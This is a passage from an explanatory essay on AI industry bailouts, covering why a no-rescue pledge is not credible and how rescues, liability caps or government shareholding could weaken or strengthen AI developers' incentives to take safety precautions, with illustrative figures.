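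### Can Congress promise not to rescue anyone?

A Senate resolution pledging no rescue would not bind a later Congress. Congress approved the 2008 bank rescue despite strong public anger. The pledge has the weakness Farhi and Tirole describe, because a rescue can become the better choice once a crisis has begun. Trout also argues that a government can't credibly promise to abandon a critical industry or the victims of a major disaster.

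Sacks's argument makes the pledge more believable if one company fails alone, because customers could switch to a rival, which could buy the failed company's data centers. The argument is much less convincing if several companies fail together because demand for AI is lower than expected. There would then be few financially healthy buyers, and pension funds and insurers might be in trouble at the same time.

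Schiff's request that regulators reduce risk and debt before a crisis is more useful than the pledge. If supervisors made insurers disclose their AI loans and hold enough capital against them, a future Congress would have less reason to break its promise. Researchers could also check whether investors believe the promise. If investors had been counting on a rescue, the interest on AI companies' bonds should rise when politicians rule one out, as it did for German savings banks when they were about to lose their guarantee. A rise could have other causes, so researchers would need to compare those bonds with similar ones that no one expects the government to protect.

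### Would a financial rescue make AI less safe?

Financial rescues could weaken or strengthen an AI developer's incentive to take precautions, though this is an inference from banking. In the first example, the precaution is worth $0.25 billion to the developer. If its owners expected a bailout to leave them $20 billion after a disaster, they would have only $30 billion at stake, and the precaution would be worth $0.15 billion. If the government instead promised to help only in a general market slump, the company's value might rise to $60 billion. The precaution would then be worth $0.3 billion, because the owners would have more to lose. Levy Yeyati and Cordella found this value effect for banks.

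In both cases the developer still refuses to pay $1 billion. The limit on what it can pay victims weakens its incentive far more than either kind of rescue does, so banning bailouts would not substitute for liability rules or safety regulation.

A rescue could matter more by increasing the amount of AI that companies build. Cheap guaranteed loans might let a developer run twice as many systems with the same care. If that doubled the yearly chance of disaster to 2%, the average harm to others would rise from $10 billion to $20 billion. But a developer running out of money may cut its safety team or release a model too early, and timely support could prevent that. Trout lists financial distress among the pressures that distort how much care companies take.

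A large court award could bankrupt an AI developer and leave its lenders with heavy losses, and those lenders might then ask Congress to cap the award. A cap would be a bailout at the victims' expense, even if the government spent nothing. If the government instead bought shares in the developer, officials might hesitate to halt a dangerous model because taxpayers would lose money. A rescue would do less damage to safety if it wiped out the shareholders, left victims' claims intact and left decisions about dangerous models to officials who weren't responsible for the investment.
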